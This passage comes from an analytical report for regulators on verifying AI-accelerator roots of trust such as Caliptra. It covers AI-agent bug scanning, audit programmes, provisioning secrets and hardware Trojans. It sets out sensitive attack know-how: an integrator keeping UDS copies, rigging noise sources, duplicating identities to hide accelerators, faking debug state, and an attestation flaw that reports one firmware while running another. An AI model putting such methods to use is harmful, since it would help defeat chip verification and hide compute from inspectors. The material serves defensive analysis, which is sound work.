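That makes 64 confirmed findings of previously unknown security-relevant bugs, but fewer distinct bugs, because the nine scans of the runtime firmware often found the same bug and the study counted it each time. One model's 24 findings came from about 16 distinct bugs, judging by their location in the code. Allowing for overlap between models, the 37 runtime firmware findings probably represent 16 to 27 bugs, for a total of 43 to 54 across all six targets.

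"Security-relevant" is also a broad term. A bug counts if attacker-controlled input can violate one of the project's security goals, or if the code lacks a countermeasure the project's threat model requires. A bug can count without a demonstrated attack on real hardware. MacDonald and colleagues added availability of the root of trust to the projects' own security goals, so some bugs that only block its services count too.

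### How reliable are the labels?

Three Caliptra maintainers from two organisations labelled 138 findings on the runtime firmware without knowing which model or method had produced them. Some of the findings came from simpler agents that MacDonald and colleagues used for comparison. More than one maintainer examined 56 of the findings, and they agreed only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. One maintainer often rejected findings that reported a missing countermeasure if an attacker couldn't exploit the gap on its own, while the main reviewer usually accepted them.

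MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves and accepted 20 of the findings as genuine. The table includes those decisions. Precision is the share of labelled findings that were genuine.

| Model | Precision on runtime firmware | Known bugs found, out of 34 | Best simpler agent on the same known bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10 of 12 sampled (83%) | 17 | 12 |
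| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 3 (100%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Six of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 24 findings were disputed. Rejecting all six would put its precision at 75%.

To measure recall, the share of existing bugs that a search finds, MacDonald and colleagues scanned a Caliptra release from March 2026 and checked the results against 34 security-relevant bugs that developers fixed from April onwards. Both Gemini models had training cutoffs in March, so they are unlikely to have learned about these bugs in training.

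Gemini 3.8 Flash's agents initially found 18 of the 34 bugs, but its reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight of them as harmless or not real, including a serious flaw in the boot code. Gemini 4 Argon found 19 and dismissed two. Both models missed ten bugs that maintainers had fixed, and finding most of those required knowledge of an outside standard or of how the hardware behaves across restarts.

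A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that code is safe. When MacDonald and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash five times on the same firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one run. The single scan of DPE flagged seven possible issues and rejected them all, although DPE accounted for 11 of the 26 findings in NCC Group's audit, more than any other component.

The study is also not fully independent. Four of its five authors worked on it while at Google, which started OpenTitan and co-founded Caliptra, and one of them now lists Caliptra as his affiliation. Their knowledge of the code probably improved the search. But they and the maintainers decided what counted as a success, which matters more because agreement between the maintainers was low.

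### One missing check

An early version of MJOLNIR found a bug that shows why these flaws are hard to detect. Other parts of an accelerator send commands to Caliptra through a shared memory area called a mailbox. Caliptra has to check who sent each command, because only privileged components may send some of them. Some commands also include a memory address that Caliptra will use on the sender's behalf.

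Version 2.1.0 of Caliptra's runtime firmware carried out several of these commands without properly checking the sender's privileges or the address. An unprivileged component could therefore misuse Caliptra's access to the chip's memory. This doesn't cause a crash, so a tool that searches for crashes would miss it.

The consequences depend on the accelerator. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes a denial of service that requires a local attacker with some privileges, and rates the bug's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. MacDonald and colleagues say it could also allow arbitrary access to memory. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) notes that any impact beyond denial of service depends on how the integrator built the chip.

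The chip vendor can fix this bug with new runtime firmware. CHIPS Alliance raises the firmware's security version number when a serious flaw requires it, and chips can then reject older versions.

### Flaws that stay in the chip

Boot code and RTL can't be corrected this way. The fab builds the boot code into read-only memory as a pattern in the silicon, and the RTL determines how the transistors connect. A corrected release helps only chips that the fab hasn't made yet. For an existing chip, the integrator can at most try to block access to the flaw, for example by changing other firmware.

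The flaw that Gemini 3.8 Flash's reviewing agent dismissed is of this kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), it affects versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's boot code in subsystem mode. During a firmware update, Caliptra verifies the new image in memory elsewhere on the chip, then copies it in. Because the boot code doesn't check that the image is in the approved area, compromised firmware on the MCU can change it between the check and the copy. Caliptra then runs the changed firmware but keeps reporting the hash of the version it verified.

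The flaw has a medium severity score of 5.6, partly because the attacker must already control the MCU's firmware and find unprotected memory that Caliptra can reach. The score understates the problem for a regulator. A cloud company may have other ways to notice a compromised machine, but a remote inspector may have only the attestation report, which this flaw makes false.

The flaw also resembles the high-risk one that NCC Group found in 2023, because in both cases Caliptra checks one image and runs another. The team fixed the earlier flaw, but this one appeared after subsystem mode gave Caliptra a new way to load firmware. An audit of one version is therefore poor evidence that the next is secure.

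Another flaw, described in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11836*, affects boot code from both the 2.0 and 2.1 series. A token that the integrator issues to unlock debugging on one chip can also work on another chip that shares its unlock key. The attacker needs access to the integrator's signing service, and this flaw doesn't affect chips with a different key.

### Who reviews a chip under SAFE

NCC Group audited Caliptra under SAFE, the Open Compute Project's review programme. SAFE also covers closed designs, because a vendor can show its source code to a reviewer without publishing it.

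Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the device vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list and negotiates the scope of the work. The vendor therefore normally pays, although a customer such as a cloud company can request a review. For Caliptra, which has no single vendor, Microsoft hired the reviewer.

A technical committee approves reviewers, first for a probationary year and then for one to three years at a time, and can withdraw approval for poor work. Reviewers must not be controlled by a company they audit or have links to a firm that sells vulnerabilities. The vendor still chooses which reviewer to hire, so reviewers have a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness.

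Reviews have three scopes. Scope 1 covers architecture and source code, Scope 2 covers the boundaries between components, and Scope 3 covers physical attacks. The framework suggests Scope 3 for a processor's root of trust that holds a long-term device key. For such parts, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), a brochure from an approved reviewer, recommends reading the RTL and testing the physical chip. A regulator should ask which scope a review covered, because a Scope 1 review reveals little about what an operator could do to the chip in a laboratory.

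A complete review produces three documents:

| Document | Contents | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope document | What the reviewer examined | Everyone |
| Short-form report | The vendor, device, a hash of the firmware, and each vulnerability with a severity score | Everyone, once published |
| Detailed report | Full findings, methods, limits and recommendations | The vendor, usually under a confidentiality agreement |

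The vendor also controls publication. The reviewer releases nothing unless the vendor asks, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025). A vendor that dislikes the result can keep it private, but then can't claim SAFE endorsement for that firmware. It can also leave flaws that need more time to fix out of the published report, typically for up to 90 days. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, cloud customers can still learn about these flaws under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator without such an agreement might learn about them later than the companies it regulates.

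SAFE reviews have no pass or fail result, but the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* describes a device as "approved" once its report has been submitted. A buyer could take that to mean the review found no problems. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a separate set of security requirements for devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* presents it as the standard that vendors build towards and that SAFE reviewers then check devices against.

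The framework lists GPUs and accelerators among its intended devices, so an AI accelerator could go through SAFE, but that doesn't establish that any has. IOActive's public example is a review of a threat model for the memory maker SK hynix. A regulator interested in a particular accelerator should look for its report in SAFE's public repository, where vendors must publish if they want the endorsement.

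SAFE and Caliptra have some of the same backers. The Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE* lists programme leads from Google and Microsoft, which also help govern Caliptra. NCC Group helped design SAFE's testing methods before its Caliptra audit became public. These links don't make the audit wrong, but a government that distrusts the American technology industry may want to choose and pay its own reviewer, which it can do for Caliptra without anyone's permission.

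### Do open designs help attackers?

Supporters of openness can point to these bugs as proof that public code gets better. NCC Group found flaws before Caliptra 1.0, and developers fixed them. MJOLNIR has checked more than 800 proposed code changes in four months, some of which might otherwise have introduced new flaws. When the Open Compute Project launched SAFE, Shawn Moyer of the security firm Atredis Partners welcomed it as a step towards ending the use of confidentiality agreements to hide vulnerabilities.

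Much of the scrutiny of Caliptra came from insiders and paid consultants, who didn't need the code to be public. A company with a closed design could also hire NCC Group or run MJOLNIR on its private code. Publishing the code lets outsiders repeat and check the work, which no outsider can do with NVIDIA's closed security processors. A Chinese or European laboratory could scan the same Caliptra release with the public version of MJOLNIR, dispute the 26 adjudicated labels, or examine the "unsafe" blocks that NCC Group left out.

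Critics can reply that attackers get the same access, and *SYNFI* acknowledges that publishing a chip's design could help them find ways to attack it. One MJOLNIR scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware with Gemini 4 Argon cost only about $31. Defenders also have to find every usable flaw, while an attacker needs just one.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. They can't exploit it on chips that receive the update, but a flaw in boot code remains in every chip already made. The flaw that lets Caliptra attest to firmware it isn't running is now public. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details of their new findings to avoid helping attackers, and OpenPRoT keeps vulnerability reports private until an agreed date.

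Secrecy has not protected closed boot code very well, though. MacDonald and colleagues cite permanent flaws in the boot code of Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch that outsiders learned to exploit. Secrecy can delay an attacker, which may be useful for a chip with a short life. But it also hides the design from the regulator, while a well-funded operator with the chip in its laboratory may work it out anyway.

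For a regulator, the case for openness is therefore stronger before manufacture than after it. If reviewers have several months to search the final boot code and RTL before the integrator sends the design to the fab, defenders can still fix the flaws reviewers find. Publishing the design only after the chips exist would give attackers the same information when defenders could no longer correct permanent flaws.

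### Comparing open and closed designs

These counts don't show that Caliptra has more bugs than a closed root of trust. Of the 34 known bugs that MacDonald and colleagues used, only five had an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. They found the other 29 by reading Caliptra's history of code changes. If a closed product had the same history, the public might have heard of only five bugs. The difference would be smaller than 29, however, because some of those bugs were in unfinished features.

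A fair comparison of open and proprietary code would apply the same search to both. MJOLNIR can use models that run on a vendor's own computers, so the vendor could scan secret code without sending it to an AI company. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* says its analysis would work on proprietary designs. SAFE's short-form reports can be compared because they list vulnerabilities in a common format, but the comparison is cruder because vendors choose the scope and may publish only after fixing the bugs. Both academic studies examined only open projects, so neither gives a figure for closed ones.

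### From audited source to running firmware

Even a perfect audit helps only if the accelerator runs the code that the auditor read. An inspector can check this with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, down to the last bit. The check has four steps:

1. The inspector downloads the source of the audited release and the exact versions of the tools that its developers used.
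2. It builds the firmware and calculates the hash.
3. It compares this hash with the one in the auditor's report.
4. It asks the accelerator for a fresh attestation report and looks for the same hash.

The inspector can't recreate the vendor's and owner's signatures without their private keys, so the comparison has to cover only the code that the chip measures. If the build isn't reproducible, the inspector's own hash won't match the auditor's, so only step 4 is left. The inspector can look for the firmware hash from a SAFE report in the attestation report, but has to trust the auditor that this firmware was built from the source code.

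MacDonald and colleagues pinned the versions of each project's tools so that their tests would build consistently on different computers. This suggests that reproducible builds are practical for Caliptra and OpenTitan, but it doesn't prove that the firmware shipped by vendors can be rebuilt bit for bit. A vendor that adapts the MCU's firmware would also have to publish its changes. Otherwise, the inspector can match that firmware to a hash but not to any source.

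An inspector can build the published boot code and calculate its hash, but can't check it against the copy inside the chip, because nothing measures that copy. Finding out what the fab put there requires a physical examination, which a later section covers. The version number can also mislead, because CHIPS Alliance numbers the RTL, boot code and firmware separately. If a vendor says an accelerator uses "Caliptra 2.1", an inspector can't tell from that alone whether its boot code is one of the two releases with the attestation flaw.

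On a chip with that flaw, all four steps could succeed while the accelerator ran something else. The inspector's hash would match the auditor's, and the chip would report the same hash with a valid signature, because it had verified the image before the attacker changed it.

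## What must the integrator still be trusted to do?

An integrator can leave Caliptra's public code unchanged and still keep a copy of the secret that identifies each chip, or give Caliptra false information to sign. The code doesn't include the secrets a factory puts into a chip or the wiring between Caliptra and the rest of the accelerator. The integrator, usually the chip vendor, is responsible for both. Version 2 of Caliptra makes some abuses harder, but a buyer with a finished chip can't confirm that the integrator behaved honestly.

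### From blank silicon to a locked chip

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how to prepare a chip that has Caliptra in subsystem mode. The guide is only advice, so a manufacturer can depart from it and still use the Caliptra name. It also doesn't cover how to secure the factory's computers and networks.

A circuit called the lifecycle controller records the chip's state in fuses, so the chip can move forward through the states but never back. Each state enables or disables two kinds of access to the chip. JTAG, a standard port, lets engineers control a processor and read its memory. Design-for-test (DFT) circuits let factory equipment read and set values, possibly including secrets, throughout the logic.

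| State | Purpose | What JTAG and DFT can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip | The lifecycle controller only |
| TestUnlocked | Checking that the chip works | Caliptra's processor, the MCU and the DFT circuits |
| TestLocked | Closing the chip after testing | The lifecycle controller only |
| Manuf | Installing the UDS and keys, and requesting a certificate | The lifecycle controller and, if the integrator chooses, a chip-level port |
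| Prod or ProdEnd | Normal use | The lifecycle controller only |
| RMA | Examining a returned chip | Caliptra's processor, the MCU and the DFT circuits |
| Scrap | Erasing secrets at the end of the chip's life | The lifecycle controller only |

Some moves between states require a token, a secret number that works like a password. The guide gives most of the work to a tester, a machine run by the integrator or by a contractor that packages and tests chips. The sequence is as follows:

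1. **Unlock the blank chip.** The tester sends the raw unlock token, and the chip moves from Raw to TestUnlocked. Someone who had this token and some stolen blank chips could start provisioning them without the vendor's knowledge.
2. **Test it and set the other tokens.** The tester checks the chip and burns the tokens for later states into its fuses. If a careless factory gives every chip the same tokens, one leak affects them all. A thief with the RMA token could open a finished chip for inspection.
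3. **Enter Manuf.** The tester presents another token. The chip still has no identity.
4. **Burn keys and settings.** These include the hashes of the keys that can sign firmware, the serial number, and the keys that can authorise debugging later. A dishonest tester could add a key of its own. A careless one could burn the fuse that lets the chip accept old firmware, although a verifier can detect this because the setting affects the FMC alias key's certificate.
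5. **Create the UDS.** Either the chip generates it or outside equipment does. A dishonest integrator could keep a copy.
6. **Request and sign the certificate.** Caliptra produces a CSR with an HMAC. The tester forwards both to a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that holds the vendor's signing key. The HSM checks the HMAC and signs. Someone who controlled the HSM could have it sign for a key outside any chip.
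7. **Lock the chip.** The tester moves it to Prod or ProdEnd. A careless factory might ship a chip that is still in Manuf, but Caliptra's certificates mark such a chip as not secure.

A stolen blank chip would also produce a valid HMAC in step 6, so the HMAC doesn't show that the vendor meant to make that chip. The vendor therefore has to compare the number of certificates it signs with the number of chips it ordered.

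The guide contradicts itself about Manuf, the state in which the chip gets its UDS. Its text says debug access reopens, but its table shows both processors closed to debugging unless someone unlocks it separately. The table is more likely to be right, because the main CHIPS Alliance specification requires the factory to keep Caliptra's debugging locked while it installs secrets. An integrator that followed the text could leave the UDS accessible to the tester.

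### Two ways to create the UDS

In subsystem mode, the chip can generate its own UDS:

1. The tester sets a request bit through JTAG and restarts the chip.
2. Caliptra's boot code confirms that the chip is in Manuf, then reads 512 bits from Caliptra's random-number generator.
3. It sends the bits over the chip's internal bus to the fuse controller.
4. It reports that it has finished, and the factory burns the bits into the fuses.

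Alternatively, an HSM or other outside equipment generates the 512 bits, and the factory writes them into the fuses. Version 1 worked this way, and passive mode still follows version 1's rules.

*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) describes the same choice for devices in general. A private key made on the device never has to leave it, but the device may not have a random-number generator that anyone can verify. Outside equipment makes good randomness easier to ensure, but it might expose the key to people or machines in the factory. Making keys outside the device also has a commercial advantage, because the factory can prepare certificates in advance and the production line doesn't have to wait for the certificate authority.

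If outside equipment creates the value, whoever runs that equipment can record it. The value in the fuses is still scrambled, and Caliptra uses its obfuscation key to calculate the real UDS:

UDS = D(K, fuse value)

Here K is the obfuscation key and D is the unscrambling function. An integrator that knows both inputs to D can calculate the UDS and then the chip's IDevID private key. It could sign as that chip from anywhere, unless the verifier relied on an LDevID that included field entropy. The integrator may promise to delete its records, but it can't prove that no copy survives.

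If the chip generates the value, the factory doesn't need to see it, but the integrator built two of the parts involved. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification*, the physical noise for Caliptra's random-number generator comes in on four wires from the surrounding chip. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025), the integrator must also replace the example internal bus with its own, and it sets the address to which Caliptra sends the new value. A dishonest integrator could design the bus to record the value on its way to the fuses.

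A rigged noise source would be even harder to notice. Suppose it looked random but could lead to only 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) different fuse values. The integrator could calculate the IDevID public key for each value and compare it with the key in the chip's certificate. At a trillion guesses a second, the rate used earlier for field entropy, this would take about one second per chip.

A buyer of 10,000 such accelerators might check whether any two share a secret. There are about 50 million pairs, each with a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of matching, so the chance of any match is about 0.005%. The buyer would almost certainly see 10,000 different public keys and suspect nothing.

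The buyer also can't tell afterwards which method the factory used. Both methods leave 512 bits in the same fuses, and Caliptra derives keys from them in the same way. The certificate fields that CHIPS Alliance specifies don't include the origin of the UDS. A vendor could add it, but the buyer would have to trust the vendor's claim.

### Secrets missing from the public code

Caliptra's public RTL has inputs for certain secret constants but doesn't contain their values. The integrator chooses those values, ideally just before it sends the design to the fab.

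| Constant | Size | What someone who knew it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation key | 256 bits | Turn copied fuse values into a chip's identity keys |
| CSR HMAC key | 512 bits | Forge a certificate request for a key outside any chip |
| Raw unlock token | 128 bits in OpenTitan | Start provisioning stolen or surplus blank chips |

The third constant comes from OpenTitan. Trippel and colleagues say that Caliptra's lifecycle controller is based on OpenTitan's. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the silicon creator chooses the raw unlock token, which is the same in every chip of a design. The other tokens are in fuses, so they can differ from chip to chip.

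An OpenTitan chip contains only a hash of the raw unlock token, so reverse-engineering the circuit doesn't reveal the token itself. The controller also allows a total of 24 state changes and attempts, and counts each attempt before checking the token. An outsider therefore has practically no chance of guessing the 128-bit token, but the people who chose it already know it.

The obfuscation key can prevent any one company from learning the UDS. A testing contractor may see the fuse values but not the key, while the fab receives the key in the chip's layout but may never see the fuse values. The protection fails if the two share what they know, or if one company does both jobs. OpenTitan similarly assumes for its own chips that the fab does not collude with the testing company to defeat the check that a chip is genuine before it gets its identity.

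The integrator is in a stronger position than either of them because it chose the obfuscation key and may also run the equipment that creates the fuse values.

Even a key that the integrator guards well may not stay secret for long. CHIPS Alliance advises treating any key built into the RTL as low in value, and as worthless within a number of quarters. An attacker in the supply chain could take one chip apart to find the key, and the loss of a single chip would alarm nobody. The integrator can avoid a shared key by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a value from tiny manufacturing differences between chips.

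Two vendors could use the same release of Caliptra but handle its secrets differently. The first lets each chip generate its own UDS and takes the obfuscation key from a PUF. The second writes in UDS values from an HSM, uses one obfuscation key for all its chips, and keeps a database of the UDS values and the key. An inspector would find no difference between their Caliptra RTL, and both vendors' chips would produce valid reports. But the second vendor could impersonate any chip it had sold, at least until the buyer burned field entropy.

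### Duplicated secrets, leaked secrets and forged requests

CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to consider physical attacks and threats to the IDevID, including duplicated secrets, a leaked obfuscation key and forged certificate requests.

| Threat | Version 1 | Version 2 | What a buyer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside equipment gives several chips the same secret | Vendor's procedures have to prevent it | On-chip generation avoids it in subsystem mode, if the noise source is sound | Two chips with the same IDevID public key |
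| Someone uses the obfuscation key to reveal a UDS | Possible for anyone with the key and the fuse value | Still possible, but on-chip generation gives the factory fewer chances to copy the value | Nothing until someone uses the stolen identity |
| Someone on the factory network swaps a CSR | Caliptra does not prevent it | An HMAC protects the CSR | The certificate doesn't match the chip's own key |

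Duplication is especially useful for hiding accelerators. Suppose a vendor writes the same fuse value into accelerators A and B, which have the same obfuscation key. Both then have the same UDS and IDevID. The operator registers A with an inspector and sends B to a secret data centre. B can answer a challenge meant for A, and any certificate for A's IDevID also matches B.

An inspector who keeps one register for all operators would notice the duplicate if both chips enrolled, but B will never enroll. If the operator burned field entropy into A under supervision, A's LDevID would no longer match B's, provided the vendor couldn't predict or copy the new bits.

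Version 2's clearest improvement is the HMAC on the CSR, but it doesn't protect the buyer against the vendor, as explained earlier. On-chip generation could do more for a buyer who distrusts the factory, but it is optional, and passive mode doesn't offer it.

### An honest circuit with false inputs

A vendor could still make Caliptra sign a false report without ever copying a secret. Caliptra can't directly inspect the accelerator's computing units, memory or debug ports, so it relies on the surrounding chip for information about them.

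| Input | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware hashes | The vendor's code supplies them | Caliptra hashes the MCU's firmware in memory; the MCU sends it the rest of the firmware to hash |
| Control over starting firmware | The vendor's own root of trust decides | Caliptra sends a "go" signal, which the integrator connects to the other processors |
| Debug state | The surrounding chip sets it | Caliptra's public lifecycle controller sets it; the integrator decides what each debug level opens elsewhere |
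| Serial number | The factory burns it into fuses | The same |

In passive mode, as discussed earlier, the vendor's boot code can send Caliptra the hash of one program and run another.

The debug state reported to Caliptra can be false too. In passive mode, Caliptra receives it as a three-bit value, where 111 means a finished chip with debugging locked and 011 means a finished chip with debugging open. When debugging opens, Caliptra erases its secrets, and the FMC alias certificate it issues in that state records that debugging is open. CHIPS Alliance requires the integrator to signal open debugging whenever the chip as a whole enters a debug state.

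If the integrator fixed the value at 111 instead, engineers could open the GPU's debug port and read a customer's data. The Caliptra circuit would still work exactly as published, and it would continue to report that debugging was locked.

Subsystem mode makes this deception harder because the lifecycle controller is part of the public design, and the integrator must use it unchanged to qualify for the Caliptra name. But the integrator can decide what each of up to eight debug levels unlocks in the rest of the accelerator. It could also add a debug port not connected to Caliptra's controller.

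Firmware control in subsystem mode has a similar limit. Once Caliptra approves a program for another processor, it sets a "go" signal. According to CHIPS Alliance, the chip's design must prevent the program from running before then. However, the integrator is responsible for everything beyond the subsystem's boundary. If a GPU's management processor did not wait for the signal, it could run firmware that Caliptra had not checked.

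The MCU's firmware also needs checking. As it receives a program for another processor, it can send the program to Caliptra's hashing circuit and write it directly to its destination. Malicious firmware could send the approved program to be hashed but write a different one to the destination. Caliptra measures the MCU's firmware, so an inspector could look for this trick if the vendor published the source code.

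Caliptra may also miss events between reports. Its cumulative measurements record every firmware version since power-on, so if Caliptra's own firmware goes from version A to B and back to A, they show that B ran. For other parts of the accelerator, Caliptra records an update or restart only when the surrounding chip reports it. A vendor could run different firmware on one of those parts for an hour, restore the approved version and report neither change.

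The integrator must also supply the identifiers. The factory writes a 128-bit serial number into the fuses (CHIPS Alliance lists it among the values Caliptra's boot code reads), and Caliptra copies the number into the certificates it issues. If the factory wrote a registered accelerator's number into an unregistered one, Caliptra would certify the false number. An inspector should therefore identify accelerators by public key rather than serial number.

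Caliptra identifies the sender of a command by a label that the integrator's bus supplies. A wiring mistake could therefore give an ordinary component the privileges of a trusted one, even if Caliptra's code checks every label correctly.

Neither mode can reveal a hidden function in the accelerator's fixed circuits, because such a function needs no firmware that Caliptra could measure.

### What could make the integrator easier to trust

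Four remedies would each address part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would help prevent | What it would leave open | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip UDS generation | Copying by factory staff and equipment | A rigged noise source or bus | Available in subsystem mode, but buyers can't see whether a vendor used it |
| Signing by the buyer | False certificates under the vendor's root key | False entries in the vendor's list of CSRs | Caliptra's designers describe it for made-to-order chips |
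| Witnessed provisioning | Requests from chips that don't exist, and undisclosed injection of secrets | Hidden circuits and false inputs | Familiar for certificate authorities' keys; not part of Caliptra's guide |
| Published integration report | Careless wiring and undisclosed design choices | Differences between the report and the finished chip | Audit programmes exist, but vendors largely control publication |

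These entries describe what the specifications and audit programmes provide for, not whether any accelerator now on sale uses one of the remedies.

Having the buyer sign the certificates is the easiest option to arrange, because the vendor only has to send its certificate signing requests to someone else. But the buyer still has to trust the vendor's list. Witnessed provisioning could remove the need for that trust.

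An outside endorser could send a witness to the factory with the endorser's own computer. The witness would confirm that a chip was in the Raw state with blank fuses, then watch the tester start the chip's UDS generation. The witness would collect the CSR over a cable directly to the chip and stay until the chip reached Prod or ProdEnd. The endorser could then sign for the key in the CSR because its witness had seen where the key came from. It wouldn't need the vendor's certificate or the secret behind the HMAC.

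The witness would have to be there when the chip produces the CSR for its IDevID, because a finished chip can't produce a new one. It should also check the tester's software, since a dishonest program could write a known UDS into the chip while displaying that the chip had generated its own. For a large order, the endorser could connect its own recording equipment to the production line instead of having someone watch every chip.

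The nearest established practice is the key ceremony, in which several trusted people together gain access to an important signing key. Richardson cites the root key for DNSSEC, which protects internet domain names from forgery. The pieces needed to use that key are on smartcards in a vault, and trusted people carry the keys to the vault. Such a ceremony is easier to organise for one signing key than for thousands of accelerators, each with its own secret.

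A witness still couldn't see whether the noise source was honest or the bus recorded the UDS. To assess those risks, someone has to examine the integrator's design. NCC Group (2023) audited the shared Caliptra design for Microsoft, which is a different task from checking how a vendor has built it into an accelerator. A useful integration report would state:

- which version and mode of Caliptra the accelerator uses
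- who creates the UDS, and which companies know the obfuscation key and CSR HMAC key
- how the noise source works and how the reviewer tested it
- which debug ports exist, and which ones Caliptra's lifecycle controller governs
- which processors can start without Caliptra's "go" signal
- which components can send Caliptra privileged commands

The vendor could publish these facts without revealing any keys. An independent reviewer would have to check them against the accelerator's full RTL, which vendors normally keep secret.

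## Can anyone check that the fab made the published design?

An inspector can compare a finished chip with its layout in detail, but this destroys the chip and requires a layout file that the integrator normally keeps secret. The smallest process covered by one of the few public datasets for such comparisons is 28 nanometres, which is several generations older than the ones fabs use for leading accelerators. Methods that leave the chip intact either can't show individual gates or are too slow to cover a whole security block.

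### From source code to silicon

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) divides chip design and manufacturing into five phases: RTL design, synthesis, layout, fabrication and packaging. The table also lists masks, the patterned plates a fab uses to print each layer of a chip.

| Step | Result | How the circuit could change | What an outside inspector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL design | Source code | The integrator edits the public code | The public code, but not the integrator's copy |
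| Synthesis | Netlist: a list of logic gates and their connections | A corrupted software tool adds or removes gates | Nothing |
| Layout | GDSII file: a geometric blueprint of every layer | Someone alters the file before or after it leaves the integrator | Nothing |
| Masks | Printing plates | A fab employee alters the patterns | Nothing |
| Fabrication | Silicon chips | The fab changes a material or a process step | Nothing |
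| Packaging | Finished accelerator | Someone substitutes a different chip | The accelerator, if its owner agrees |

An inspector can't repeat synthesis and layout the way they can rebuild firmware. The layout depends on the design software, its settings, the fab's cell library and the rest of the accelerator, so two integrators that start from identical Caliptra code will get different layouts.

To check a chip gate by gate, an inspector would need the final layout and a description of what each cell in the fab's confidential library does. The integrator also has a reason to withhold the layout, because it contains any secret constants built into the RTL, such as Caliptra's obfuscation key. Deriving that key from a PUF would remove this reason.

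Someone can alter the circuit even if the fab as a whole is honest. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that an attacker could intercept the layout file, break into the fab's file storage or be a single employee with access. The normal production line would then manufacture the altered design. They recommend authenticating the files, restricting access and logging every change before spending money on microscopes.

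### Small changes that tests miss

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Many Trojans have a trigger, which detects a particular condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. In a root of trust, the payload might make random numbers predictable or let ordinary firmware read a secret. The chip can pass every test until the trigger fires.

The public evidence is mostly laboratory demonstrations. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014, extended from a 2013 paper) that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. They showed that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by changing only its doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. One of their two targets was a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. A similar change in an accelerator's root of trust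 could have the same effect as a rigged noise source.

The change left the wires and the visible transistor structures the same, so Becker and colleagues argued that it would escape most detection methods, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip" (a sample known to be genuine).

That claim was too strong. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues examined a chip that used the same principle to resist reverse engineering. They removed its upper layers and could distinguish all four combinations of doping with a scanning electron microscope. But an inspector has to photograph the layer of contacts just above the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

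In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) added a tiny analogue circuit to a processor and had the chip manufactured. According to their abstract, reproduced on the Pwnie Awards website, the attack let an ordinary program gain the processor's highest privileges, and a diverse set of test programs failed to trigger it.

In their slides, Yang and colleagues explain why this is hard to detect. Visual inspection and electrical measurements catch large Trojans, while testing and analysis catch small ones that are always active. Their circuit was small and inactive until triggered. The experiment is stronger evidence for their conclusion about the test programs than for their suggestion that the attack would evade the other known defences.

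*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) groups the defences into physical inspection, analysis of the design and layout, sensors and self-tests inside the chip, and statistical screening of electrical measurements. But Trippel and colleagues note that electrical measurements can reveal only differences larger than the normal variation between chips, and often require comparison with a golden chip, one known to be unaltered. If someone has altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same change, so the inspector may have no golden chip.

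Trippel and colleagues propose protecting the layout before manufacture by surrounding its most sensitive wires with guard wires, so an attacker can't attach a new circuit without disturbing the guards. After manufacture, an inspector can send an electrical pulse down a guard wire and check its reflections for signs of tampering. The guards added about 1% overhead in tests. They don't protect against an attacker who replaces one existing gate with another.

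### Four chips under an electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope can show the structures that distinguish one type of gate from another. It images only the surface, so technicians have to grind or etch away material first, which destroys the chip.

In 2023 Puschner and others tested how well this works on four chips from processes between 90 and 28 nanometres. To simulate chips that didn't match their designs, one team altered copies of the layout files. Another team then compared the altered files with images taken from the backs of the chips. Dorschel and colleagues give the results for replaced cells, the small building blocks that implement logic gates, and compare them with results from their own method on the same images.

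| Process | Cells replaced | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms with the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 3 | 343 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 replacements, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The newer method found all 24, but on the 65-nanometre chip it misclassified bright spots in the images as parts of the circuit, so a person would have thousands of false alarms to examine.

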